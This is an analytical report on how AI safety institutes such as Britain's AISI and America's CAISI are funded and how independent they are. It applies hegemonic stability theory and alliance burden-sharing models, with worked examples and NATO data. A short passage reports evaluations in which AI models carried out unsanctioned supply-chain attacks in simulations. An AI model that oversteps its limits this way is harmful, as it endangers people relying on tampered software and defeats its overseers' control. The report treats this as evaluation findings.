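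The halt to publishing was not complete either. In July 2026 AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models on cyber capability. That finding suits an administration that wants to show American AI is ahead. One case doesn't establish that CAISI is allowed to publish only such findings, but that pattern would be worrying for countries whose citizens mostly use American models.

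Outsiders also couldn't see the government's rules for reviewing models. In September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish its framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). By then the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most restricted models, according to two unnamed people cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary.

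### Company money and credits

Company donations helped the Alignment Project grow from about £15 million, when AISI announced it in summer 2025, to over £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the increase. The UK government also lists Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as backers but does not say how much each gave.

A larger promise came with the October 2026 Budget. The government set aside £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic promised £200 million in credits, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Credits are prepaid use of a company's own models. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the £200 million is the price of the credits rather than what the companies would spend to provide them. If a company spends 40p on computing for every £1 of use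 it sells, £200 million in credits would cost the companies £80 million, and less if they had computers standing idle. The lab can't pay biologists with credits, and an order like the one in June would make the credits worthless while it lasted.

Supporters of company funding can argue that it makes an institution harder to close. A programme with more than a dozen backers can survive the loss of one, and a minister who cancelled it would have to explain why Britain was turning private money away. The companies don't face elections, and they have reasons to continue, since they need the research and benefit from free expert testing.

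Company contributions are too small to make much difference. OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover AISI's costs for about a month, and it is earmarked for research grants, so it can't pay for testing. Company money might keep the grants going if public funding fell for a year or two, but testing would still need public funds.

The opposite worry is that an institute will go easy on companies that fund its work. AISI's 2026 publications are fairly reassuring. On 28 September, seven months after the government announced OpenAI's gift, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.) In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued the same kind of attack. These findings were embarrassing for two of its backers. However, outsiders can't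 tell whether AISI's staff softened a finding or decided not to run a test.

Nor did funding guarantee access. Anthropic was already backing the Alignment Project when it left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

Access probably gives the companies more power over AISI than their donations do. If OpenAI stopped donating, some researchers would lose grants, but if it stopped sharing unreleased models, AISI could no longer test a leading developer's models before release, which is one of its main jobs. AISI would have reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI even if it took no money from the company, so refusing donations would remove only a small part of the dependence.

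Personal ties are a further concern. Matt Clifford, who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which also backs the Alignment Project, took a role at Anthropic in 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister when AISI began, became an adviser to Anthropic. Acoba, the committee that vets former ministers' jobs, noted that people could see some of his initiatives in office as benefiting such a company (*Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*). Neither appointment is evidence that anyone interfered with a test, but both make it harder for AISI to convince other countries that it is independent of the companies.

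### What institutes can share, and what a government can switch off

Even an institute with full access can pass on only part of what it learns. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) proposes that before the British or American institute shares information with the Network, it should ask whether the information contains a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more powerful AI or misuse AI.

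| Information | Share with the Network? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and software, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute | Yes, by default | Useful to others, with little risk |
| Early research, detailed test methods, forecasts, test results after a model's release | Case by case | Some methods could help attackers, and detailed results could upset developers |
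| Test results before release, access to unreleased models, company secrets, detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers | No, though perhaps with a close ally | A leak could help competitors, hostile states or thieves |

An institute that shares results too widely could lose access to models and so have less to share. If AISI passed unreleased results to the other nine members of the Network and one of them leaked the results, the developer could refuse to hand over its next model. AISI can't compel the developer to do so, so it has to protect the company's secrets even from friendly governments.

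The institutes' practice largely fits Thurnherr's scheme. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to share access to models and test them jointly. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. AISI's May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute covers research findings and best practice in evaluation. The Network's meeting in Seoul, which AISI wrote about in July 2026, also dealt with methods. The most sensitive sharing has therefore depended on trust between the British and American governments, and the September request weakened that trust.

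Published findings and software are much harder to take away than access to models. Anyone can download Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, and keep using it even if AISI closes. A closed model runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can shut out a single user, or a government can tell it to shut out a whole country, without affecting anyone else. Economists call this kind of good excludable. The United States can therefore put pressure on other countries' institutes without cutting any funding, which matters for theories in which a dominant state can coerce as well as provide. Withholding access also reduces the supply of new findings, and the old ones become less useful as companies replace their models.

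Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would let an institute continue some of its work without company support. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An institute that lost access to closed models could therefore still study cyber capabilities about half a year behind the best. But it couldn't find the flaws in a particular closed model before its release. After release it could buy access, but the safeguards in the public version might hide what the model can do. AISI ran its December test of GPT-6.2 Astra with those safeguards removed.

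## Does a shared institution need a dominant power to pay for it?

A shared institution probably doesn't need a dominant power to fund it, because any large economy could afford to run an institute the size of AISI alone. It is more likely to need one for access to the leading closed models, because American companies own most of them and Washington can tell those companies whom to serve. Hegemonic stability theory, which scholars developed to explain why world trade and finance opened up and then collapsed, helps to explain this difference, although it has a poor record of explaining history.

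### Paying for others, or making others pay

The theory grew out of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump was so deep and so long because no country kept its market open to other countries' unsold goods or lent to them in a panic. Britain, which had done so before 1914, could no longer afford to, and the United States could but declined. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) quotes his conclusion that the world economy needs a stabilizer, and only "one stabilizer".

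A stable world economy is a public good, so small countries are tempted to free ride. Only a state that gains more than the full cost has reason to pay for it alone.

Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, argued that a dominant state supports open trade for more selfish reasons. He assumed that governments care about national income, growth, social stability and their power over others. A big, advanced economy depends less on trade than its partners do, so closing its borders would hurt it less, and it can threaten to do so to get its way. It therefore gains from open trade, and it can bring others in by offering access to its market or withholding aid.

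In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin describes a dominant state that acts like a government collecting taxes. Even if it could pay for everything itself, it makes weaker states contribute and divides the benefits in its own favour. In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), Snidal called the version in which the dominant state pays "benevolent" and the version in which it makes others pay "coercive".

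Suppose a body costs 100 and is worth 120 to a dominant state and 30 to each of two smaller ones. A benevolent leader pays the full 100 and comes out 20 ahead, while the others get 30 each for nothing. A coercive leader charges each of them 25, pays the remaining 50 and comes out 70 ahead. The smaller states still come out 5 ahead, so they may not object much. This is one reason Lanoszka (2011), in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between coercion and consent. If the leader charged each of them 40, though, they would pay only because they feared losing something else, such as a trade deal.

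### Three periods out of six

Krasner tested the theory on trade from 1820 to the mid-1970s. He counted trade as becoming more open when tariffs fell, trade grew relative to national income and countries traded less within regional blocs. He measured power by comparing the leading state with its nearest rival on income per head, size of economy, share of world trade and share of foreign investment. The table uses his figures for trade shares, where 2 means the leader had twice the share of the next country.

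| Period | What happened to trade | Leader's trade share relative to the next country | Did the theory fit, in Krasner's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Opened | Britain: 2.01 in 1860, 2.22 in 1880 | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Closed modestly | Britain: 2.17 in 1890 | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Opened | Britain: 1.20 in 1913 | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | Closed | United States: 1.26 in 1928, 1.13 in 1937 | Not fully |
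| 1945–1960 | Opened | United States: 1.44 in 1950, 2.15 in 1958 | Yes |
| 1960 to mid-1970s | Stayed open | United States: 1.18 in 1973 | Not fully |

Even the theory's three successes depend on how power is measured. Britain's lead in trade barely shrank between 1880 and 1890, so the modest closure of trade in those years fits the theory only if Britain's falling lead in income per head counts for more. Britain was also never dominant in economic size. In 1880 its economy was about four-fifths as large as America's.

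The theory has the most trouble explaining the years between the world wars. By 1928 the American economy was more than three times as large as the next largest, yet Congress raised tariffs in 1922 and again in 1930. The United States also did little to support the international monetary system. Britain was too weak to act as lender of last resort, and in 1933 President Roosevelt took the dollar off gold shortly before a conference meant to stabilise currencies. Krasner suggested that America's lead in trade may have been too small for it to open the trading system. But if defenders of the theory can choose the measure of dominance after seeing the result, they can make the theory fit almost any outcome.

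Krasner amended his theory to allow for a delay between a change in a country's power and a change in its policy. Governments keep a policy until a crisis makes it unworkable, he argued, partly because the policy enriches groups that then defend it. British free trade strengthened exporters and the City of London and weakened farmers. Britain gave it up only in 1931–32, about fifty years after its economic lead had peaked. The United States, after a century of tariffs, had many protected industries and few politicians willing to expose them to foreign competition.

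Later studies gave the theory little support. Timothy McKeown (1983) examined nineteenth-century European tariffs and found that Britain made little effort to get other governments to lower theirs. Edward Mansfield (1994) compared world trade between 1850 and 1965 with how concentrated military and economic capabilities were among the major powers. Trade was higher when capabilities were very concentrated or widely spread than when they were in between, which the theory doesn't predict. Barry Eichengreen (1989) compared the classical gold standard, its interwar successor and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates after 1945. He found that a leading economy's market power helped keep these systems stable, but that stability also required cooperation among several countries.

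Stone and colleagues describe the results on trade as mixed and the theory as "rather thoroughly discredited". They still think the distribution of power matters a great deal for cooperation, and that researchers need a better account of how.

### How a few states can replace one

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane argued that governments can cooperate without a dominant state, because institutions make it easier for them to negotiate and to see who is keeping a promise. A dominant state may have to build an institution, but the other states then have reason to keep it, because they expect to deal with each other again and starting afresh would be harder. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade pact that preceded the World Trade Organization, could not enforce its rules, but it helped governments cooperate, largely by making clear what they could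 expect of each other.

This argument works better for rules than for laboratories. Once governments have agreed on a tariff rule or a way of testing a model, keeping it costs little, but an evaluation institute has to pay for salaries and computing power every year. If the largest supporter left, the Network's shared test methods would probably outlast a laboratory which that supporter had funded.

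Both versions of the theory assume that states can't organise themselves to pay together. In his reply, Snidal argued that this is probably wrong, because a small group of states can gain enough from the good to supply it even if everyone else free rides. The smallest group that can do this is called a k-group.

A hypothetical testing body costs 100 a year and is worth 70 to country A, 45 to B, 30 to C and 15 to D. It is worth 160 to them in total, but no country gains enough to justify paying for it alone.

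| Countries paying | Their combined benefit | Do they gain if the body costs 100? | If it costs 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | No | No |
| A and B | 115 | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | 100 | They only break even | Yes |
| A, C and D | 115 | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | 75 | No | No |
| B, C and D | 90 | No | Yes |

If the body costs 100, A and B form the k-group. If A pays 60 and B pays 40, A comes out 10 ahead and B comes out 5 ahead, while C and D benefit without paying. A has good reason to keep paying, because the body would close without it. B might be tempted to stop, hoping that C and D would pay instead. They could, but A, C and D would come out only 15 ahead in total and might not agree on how to split the cost.

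If A leaves, the other three together gain only 90, so the body fails unless they can bring its cost below 90. At a cost of 80, it would survive only if all three paid. B and C would contribute at most 75 between them, so D, the smallest, would have to contribute at least 5 and could make the body fail by refusing.

The saving also must not make the body much less useful. If it became a fifth cheaper and a fifth less useful, it would be worth 72 to B, C and D but still cost them 80. For them to keep funding it at that price, it would have to keep almost nine-tenths of its value. Cutting duplicate offices might meet that condition, but cutting the team that tests for biological risks probably would not.

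Snidal also argued that a dominant state's decline can leave states better off collectively and distribute the benefits more fairly. Suppose the body was once worth 110 to A, which paid for everything. When its value to A falls to 70, B has to start contributing, so they share the cost more evenly. The body could even grow, because countries that bargain together have reason to count one another's benefits, whereas a country paying alone stops expanding the body when more spending would no longer benefit that country.

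Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed that cooperation can survive a dominant power's decline, but called Snidal's defence of the idea ill-founded and offered a different model. Bailin (2001), in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, gives a historical example. In her account, the liberal economic order continued after a group of great powers jointly took over its leadership from the United States in the mid-1970s.

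Sharing the lead may reduce how much each country contributes. In the model by Stone and colleagues, states meet repeatedly and the largest one proposes how much each should contribute. A very large leader gathers a few countries that contribute heavily. When the leader is weaker, more governments usually take part, but each may contribute less. The appeal that 20 countries and the European Commission signed in September 2026 looks somewhat like the second case, since it had broad support but no money.

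### What dominance means in AI

Britain spends several times as much on AISI as the United States spends on CAISI, and the gap is far wider relative to GDP. This contradicts the benevolent version of the theory, which predicts that the United States, with the largest economy and the most advanced AI companies, would pay the most for shared testing while smaller countries free rode.

A defender of the theory could answer that the United States is able but unwilling, as Kindleberger thought it was in the 1930s. That may be true, but it makes the theory useless for forecasting unless forecasters can recognise unwillingness before the money fails to appear. A better defence is that the United States contributes in kind, through companies that give institutes access to their models and test their own products. But the companies build those models to sell, and they give foreign institutes access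 voluntarily.

A simpler explanation for the British spending is that ministers think AISI is worth more to Britain than it costs. If so, Britain is a k-group of one, and nobody else has to pay. AISI costs far less than the goods Kindleberger was writing about, such as lending to half the world during a panic. Germany has a somewhat larger economy and could fund an institute of the same size for a slightly smaller share of GDP. If Congress abolished CAISI, Britain could make up the lost $10 million by raising AISI's budget by about 11 per cent, but it couldn't replace what CAISI's staff learn from American intelligence agencies.

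So no country is in A's position on funding, but the United States is in that position on early access to the best closed models. France, Japan and Britain could pool £1 billion and still be unable to test an unreleased American model if the US government persuaded its developer to refuse.

The coercive version of the theory fits better here, but only partly. The American order of June 2026 and the reported request in September to keep new models from AISI are both cases of a dominant state using its control over something others need. But the reported aim in September was to secure American systems first, and there is no public sign that Washington asked Britain for money, or for a larger share of the testing, in return for access. Gilpin describes a dominant state that collects contributions from others, while the United States has so far mostly used its control to decide who gets access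 first.

In his essay, Krasner gave a reason for such caution. He thought a leading state gains from open trade while it keeps its technological lead, but that sharing technology can help competitors catch up. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest may therefore want to sell its models abroad while limiting what foreigners learn about how they work. Publishing a test method fits that policy more easily than handing over an unreleased model.

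A hegemon, under a definition quoted by E-International Relations, must have raw materials, capital, a large import market and an advantage in high-value goods. In AI the nearest equivalents are probably chips, investment, customers and models. The United States is strong in all four, but they don't all affect a safety institute in the same way.

Measured by its ability to pay, the United States is less dominant than it was in 1950. Its economy is roughly one and a half times as large as China's at market exchange rates, whereas in 1950 it was more than three times as large as the Soviet Union's. Several other countries are also rich enough to run a good institute, so American wealth is a poor predictor of whether one will exist.

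Military power may explain why the United States shares sensitive results with a close ally such as Britain and with few others, but it can't explain why British access became doubtful in September 2026 and recovered in October, because the military balance hardly changed in those weeks.

Control of frontier models explains that episode best, and it is the most useful meaning of "hegemon" for predicting access. It is also the least secure kind of dominance, because a government has to persuade or compel the companies that control the models, and because that control lasts only while closed models stay well ahead of open ones.

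Krasner's delay affects how long the funding will last. Bankers and exporters defended British free trade for decades after Britain's lead had peaked. AISI is three years old, and its defenders are a small staff, some researchers with grants and a few companies that like free testing. They can write to ministers but can't swing an election, so a government that lost interest could close AISI much faster than Britain gave up free trade. The same delay may keep American funding low until a crisis changes minds in Congress.

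### Whether China would fill a gap

China is the only other country with both a very large economy and leading AI companies, and it now has its own international AI organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is based in Shanghai and is not part of the UN system, though the UN secretary-general attended the signing ceremony.

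The founders of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no Western country, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*. Membership grew quickly. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). About a month after the launch, the organization had 38 members, according to a South China Morning Post count cited in The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

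Beijing describes WAICO much as a benevolent hegemon would. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents it as a step towards making AI an "international public good". The agreement commits members to "joint contribution for shared benefit". That phrase is common in Chinese diplomacy and sets no formula for contributions, though it could mean that every member pays.

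The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) seems to have no public budget or scale of contributions. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, Veronika Blablová noted that outsiders know little about WAICO's funding or how it will work. Without that information, they cannot tell whether China is paying for everything, sharing the bill or hosting a body that will do very little.

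China's clearest promise is of training rather than money. Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years. If each place cost $10,000, which is only a guess, the offer would be worth $10 million a year, about the same as CAISI's budget. The courses would be useful to the officials and engineers who attended, but the offer wouldn't fund tests for dangerous capabilities.

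WAICO's members also seem to want other things more than safety tests. At the launch, Cambodia's prime minister asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). China has a commercial interest in meeting Cambodia's request. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reported that a large Chinese delegation at a UN summit on AI promoted free Chinese models as the future for most of the world, while leaders of the top American laboratories and Trump administration officials stayed away. China's position resembles that of Krasner's rising power, which favours open markets because it has goods to sell.

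China could therefore replace some American support without replacing the work of AISI or CAISI. WAICO might train officials, write standards and help governments adopt Chinese models. Chinese institutes could also publish tests of those models, which would help the many countries that use them. But these institutes would have little chance of getting unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Western governments would hesitate to give them sensitive results about weapons or cyber-attacks.

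China's most useful contribution to shared testing so far may be its open-weight models, which institutes can study without the Chinese government's permission. However, a company can stop releasing them at any time, and those already released soon become outdated.

Competition might bring more support from both sides, but not necessarily for safety testing. On 2 September ministers from the G20, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies. The Washington Examiner commentary *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) described the statement as the beginnings of an American answer to WAICO. The statement covered innovation policy and workforce skills, so a contest on those terms would produce more training and cheaper technology.

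It could also divide the countries that cooperate with both sides. Kazakhstan and South Africa joined WAICO in July and signed the appeal for control of frontier AI in September. Kenya also signed the appeal, and it helped launch the Network in 2024. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* lists Kenya as a founder of WAICO too, though a motoring and technology site is a weak source for a diplomatic fact. In August The Next Web reported that Washington was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps. If Washington sends it and Kenya chooses WAICO, the Network would lose its only African founding member but very little of its funding.

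## How do states divide the cost of something they all benefit from?

When each state decides for itself how much to pay towards a shared good, the total is usually too low, and the state that values the good most pays more than its share. If that state stops paying, the others replace only part of the money, and how much they replace depends mainly on the size of the second funder. These results come from a sixty-year-old economic model of military alliances, which later research on NATO supports only in part. Letting states choose how much to pay fits safety institutes better than assuming a k-group that either covers a fixed cost or fails to, because a government can also run a smaller institute.

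### Why the largest state pays more than its share

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) addresses two complaints about NATO. Americans thought they were paying too much of the bill, and the alliance never raised as many divisions as its members said it needed. The paper argues that national interest was enough to explain both, although some people blamed the smaller allies for being irresponsible.

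"An Economic Theory of Alliances", by Olson and Zeckhauser, uses the example of two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that on its own Big Atlantis would buy 30 units of defence and Little Atlantis 12. If they form an alliance and both keep buying, each benefits from all 42 units, but neither thinks the last few are worth what it pays for them, so both cut back. Big Atlantis stops cutting when the total falls to 30. Little Atlantis wanted only 12, so it has no reason to buy any, and Big Atlantis ends up buying all 30.

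The two allies also buy less in total than would be best for them jointly. Each ally pays the full cost of any unit it adds but gets only part of the benefit, so it stops buying too early. The total is efficient when the benefit of the last unit to all the allies combined equals its cost.

In practice the split is less extreme, because free protection leaves Little Atlantis with money to spare, and it may spend some of that on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser also noted that all-out war can be an exception, in which a state might not cut its own effort at all when an ally does more. Britain, for example, didn't cut its effort between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised.

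In this model, a "large" state is one that values the good highly in absolute terms. That value depends on the state's income, but also on factors such as whether it borders the enemy.

### A worked example

Three states, A, B and C, have incomes of 100, 40 and 20. Each divides its income between private spending, *x*, and a contribution to a shared good. Each tries to maximise *x*^0.7 × *G*^0.3, where *G* is the sum of the three contributions. A state on its own would spend 30 per cent of its income on the good.

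If the other states already supply an amount *S*, a state with income *m* behaves as if its income were *m* + *S*. It wants a total supply of 0.3 × (*m* + *S*), so it contributes the difference, 0.3*m* − 0.7*S*, or nothing if that is negative. Each unit the others supply therefore reduces its contribution by 0.7 units, until it contributes nothing.

When no other state pays, A contributes 30. B would contribute 12 − 21, which is below zero, so it pays nothing, and C pays nothing either. No state can do better by changing only its own contribution, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium. A pays the whole cost, although it has 62.5 per cent of the income.

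One more unit of the good would cost 1. It would be worth 1.00 to A, 0.57 to B and 0.29 to C, or 1.86 in all, so the three would gain by buying more. These values fall as the states buy more, and they add up to 1 when *G* reaches 48, which is 30 per cent of the three incomes combined. This is the efficient amount, and the states end up with less than two-thirds of it.

If A stops paying, B contributes 12, C still contributes nothing, and the total falls by 60 per cent. If B's income is 90 instead, A and B both contribute from the start, with A paying 21.8 and B 11.8, for a total of about 33.5. When A stops, B raises its contribution to 27, so the total falls by only 19 per cent. The table varies B's income while keeping A's at 100 and C's at 20.

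| B's income | Total while A pays | Total after A stops | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 7.1 | 76% |
| 40 | 30 | 12 | 60% |
| 70 | 30 | 21 | 30% |
| 90 | 33.5 | 27 | 19% |
| 100 | 35.3 | 30 | 15% |

Even a second funder as rich as the first doesn't fully replace the lost contribution. C pays only in the first row, where A has left and no remaining state is richer than C. Having many small supporters therefore gives little protection against losing a large funder, as long as each decides separately. Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that small allies could do better by forming a union. If B and C, with incomes of 40 and 20, acted as one state after A left, they would contribute 18 instead of 12.

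The example also shows why a forecaster can't tell from the second funder's current budget what it would pay if the first funder left. B, with an income of 40, pays nothing while A is there and 12 once A has left. Someone who looked only at B's current budget would have predicted that the good would disappear when A left.

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that a small transfer of income between contributors doesn't change the total they contribute. In the example with incomes of 100 and 90, moving 5 from A to B makes A pay 5 less and B pay 5 more. A larger transfer can turn a contributor into a free rider, or a free rider into a contributor, and then the total changes.

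All of this rests on strong assumptions. The three states have the same tastes, a unit costs the same and is equally useful whoever pays for it, and each state knows what the others contribute. They choose without bargaining and care about their own contribution only because it adds to the total. The assumption about knowledge matters because governments can only guess how much their partners value an institute. Barbieri and Malueg found that when contributors keep their valuations private, outside money can reduce their contributions by less than the amount given, by exactly that amount or by more.

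### When paying also buys something private

The least realistic assumption is that states care only about the total contributed. In *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, Bernheim (1986) showed that applying this assumption to people's donations leads to untenable conclusions, and called for another look at why people give. Governments give partly because a contribution often buys them something that nobody else gets.

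Economists who study alliances use a joint-product model, in which one payment produces both a shared good and a private one. Sandler and Murdoch's *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (2000) gives British troops in Northern Ireland and the Falklands as examples of defence spending that mostly benefited Britain. A government that runs an AI institute similarly gains some prestige, staff who can advise its ministers, and perhaps an advantage for its companies, none of which it can get by letting another country pay.

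The example can include this by splitting the weight of 0.3 into 0.2 for the total, *G*, and 0.1 for the state's own contribution, *g*. Each state then maximises *x*^0.7 × *G*^0.2 × *g*^0.1. The incomes are again 100, 40 and 20, and the results are rounded.

| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three value the shared good | 26.1 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 35.5 |
| A values only its private benefits | 12.5 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 23.2 |
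| A stops completely | 0 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

Every state now contributes. A still gives the largest share of its income, 26 per cent, while B and C, which gave nothing before, give 16 and 14 per cent. If A leaves altogether, the total falls by 60 per cent, just as it did without private benefits, so the others are not much better at replacing A. But private benefits give A a reason to keep contributing. If it loses interest in the shared good but still wants its own experts, it cuts its contribution by about half and the total falls by about a third.

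That forecast may be too optimistic, because it assumes that A's remaining 12.5 is as useful to B and C as before. A government that pays only for its own benefit has little reason to publish anything. Other countries can lose much of the benefit even if spending isn't cut, as they did when CAISI largely stopped publishing in 2026.

Olson and Zeckhauser thought that an alliance whose members distrusted each other might be better armed than a friendly one, because each member would benefit privately from keeping its own army. Rivalry between governments over AI could likewise increase spending on institutes while reducing what the institutes share.

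### What NATO's spending shows

NATO has the longest record for testing the model. If the model is right, allies with larger economies should spend a larger share of their income on defence. Researchers usually check this by ranking allies by the size of their economy and by the share they spend, then calculating the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match and around 0 when they are unrelated.

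| Study | Years | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and Zeckhauser | 1960 and 1964 | Correlation of 0.635 in 1960 and 0.490 in 1964, both statistically significant |
| Sandler and Murdoch | 1988–1999 | Correlation of 0.31 in 1988, 0.05 in 1996 and 0.12 in 1999, never significant |

The 1964 result depends heavily on two of the 14 countries. Removing the United States lowers the correlation to 0.36, which is not statistically significant, while removing Portugal raises it to 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share of national income on defence, 7.7 per cent, and was using its army to fight an independence movement in Angola. Its private benefits from that spending clearly outweighed the incentive to free ride.

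Outside defence, the same article found that among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, richer countries tended to pay a larger share of what the organisation had assessed them (a correlation of 0.404). For NATO's shared pipelines and depots, though, smaller allies tended to spend a larger share of their income (a correlation of −0.538 between income and the share spent). NATO members had agreed in advance what percentage of each project everyone would pay, so an ally that approved another pipeline paid only part of its cost, which weakened the usual reason to hold back. The smaller allies also had other reasons to pay, since the installations were in Europe and became the property of the countries where they stood.

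Sandler and Murdoch's review of earlier studies found that the link between an ally's size and its defence spending was significant up to 1966 and then mostly disappeared. They put this down to a change in NATO's strategy. Until the mid-1960s the alliance relied on the American nuclear threat, which protected every ally at once. In 1967 it adopted "flexible response", which required troops and conventional weapons that could stop an attack at each stage. An ally with a weak army might then invite an attack, so American missiles were no longer a full substitute for its own soldiers.

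The decline was large, but comparing figures from different studies can overstate it. In *Free-riding in alliances*, Plümper and Neumayer (2015) compare the 0.490 for 1964 with a later study by Sandler and Forbes, which found 0.319 for 1960 and 0.099 for 1975. The later study used Kendall's rank correlation, a different measure that usually gives lower values. By that measure, Olson and Zeckhauser's figure for 1964 is 0.384.

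Sandler and Murdoch also compared each ally's share of NATO's defence spending with its average share of the alliance's population, GDP and exposed borders, a rough measure of how much it had to protect. The two matched reasonably well throughout the 1990s, which fits the joint-product model, though they acknowledged that weighting the three items equally was a guess. They expected the burden to shift back to the large allies as NATO took on more crisis management abroad, which benefits everyone. In *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, Sandler and Shimizu found almost no sign of this shift until 2010, the last year they examined, although burdens had no longer matched benefits after 2002. The theory may have correctly predicted that the burden would shift towards the large allies, but it was little help in predicting when.

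Every study that compares levels of spending has a more basic problem. The United States had bases and fleets around the world for reasons unrelated to Denmark's safety, so its high spending doesn't prove that Denmark was free riding. Plümper and Neumayer therefore looked at changes in spending. They estimated how the military spending of 12 allies responded from 1956 to 1988 when American spending grew, and when Soviet spending grew faster than American spending. They counted an ally as a free rider if its two responses added up to less than 1.

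Eleven of the 12 allies were free riders by this definition, and Portugal, at 1.12, was again the exception. Norway scored 0.51 and Britain −0.36. West Germany scored 0.63, but its result didn't hold up in every check. How much an ally free rode was barely correlated with the size of its economy (0.10, which could easily be chance). Location mattered more, since allies next to a Warsaw Pact country free rode less when Portugal was left out.

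They admit that their method also has a weakness. An ally that began with a tiny army and then increased its spending as fast as the United States would not count as a free rider, however little it spent. Still, together with the fading correlations, their results make it hard to defend the claim that small states free ride more because they are small. The broader claim that states free ride at all has better support.

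A state may also spend little because it contributes in another way. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that European allies gave up the option of nuclear weapons in a Cold War bargain with the United States. If so, giving up that option was part of their contribution, and it doesn't appear in any defence budget.

Free riding also depends on whether the large ally can withhold the benefit from those who don't contribute. Elias (2017) found this in *The likelihood of local allies free-riding*, a study of 144 requests that the United States made to local allies in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. The allies free rode 45 per cent of the time.

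That possibility makes NATO's newest figures hard to interpret. In June 2025 its members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, including 3.5 per cent on core defence. Poland and the Baltic states, which are close to Russia and much smaller than the United States, already spend a larger share of GDP on defence than it does. Fear of Russia would explain this, and so would President Trump's repeated warnings that the United States might not defend allies that spent too little. The old test, the correlation between a member's size and the share of GDP it spends, can't distinguish these explanations. If every ally reached 3.5 per cent, the correlation would vanish, but that would only show that they had met a common target.

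### What the model predicts for AI institutes

If the version without private benefits were literally true, only one country would have an AI institute. In the example, B starts contributing once its income is above 70 per cent of A's, because the good has a weight of 0.3. Even Britain spends only $20 per $1 million of GDP on its AI institute, which corresponds to a weight of 0.00002. At that weight, a second country with the same tastes would contribute only if its economy were at least 99.998 per cent as large as the first country's.

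At least ten governments fund an AI safety institute or something similar, so they must be getting something for themselves. Australia set up its institute in late 2025, even though it could already read AISI's published work for free. The joint-product model explains this pattern much better. It predicts many small national institutes that exist mainly to give their own governments expertise, and too little spending on work that mostly benefits foreigners.

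Neither version predicts that Britain would pay so much more than the United States. Olson and Zeckhauser's definition of "large" allows for it, since British ministers may value the testing more. But if the only evidence for that is the size of AISI's budget, the explanation is circular. NATO's experience suggests looking instead at how exposed each country is to the danger, but Britain isn't obviously more exposed to the dangers of AI than the United States.

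AISI's testing makes American users safer at British expense. Under the model, this means the United States is free riding on Britain and would have more reason to fund CAISI if AISI closed.

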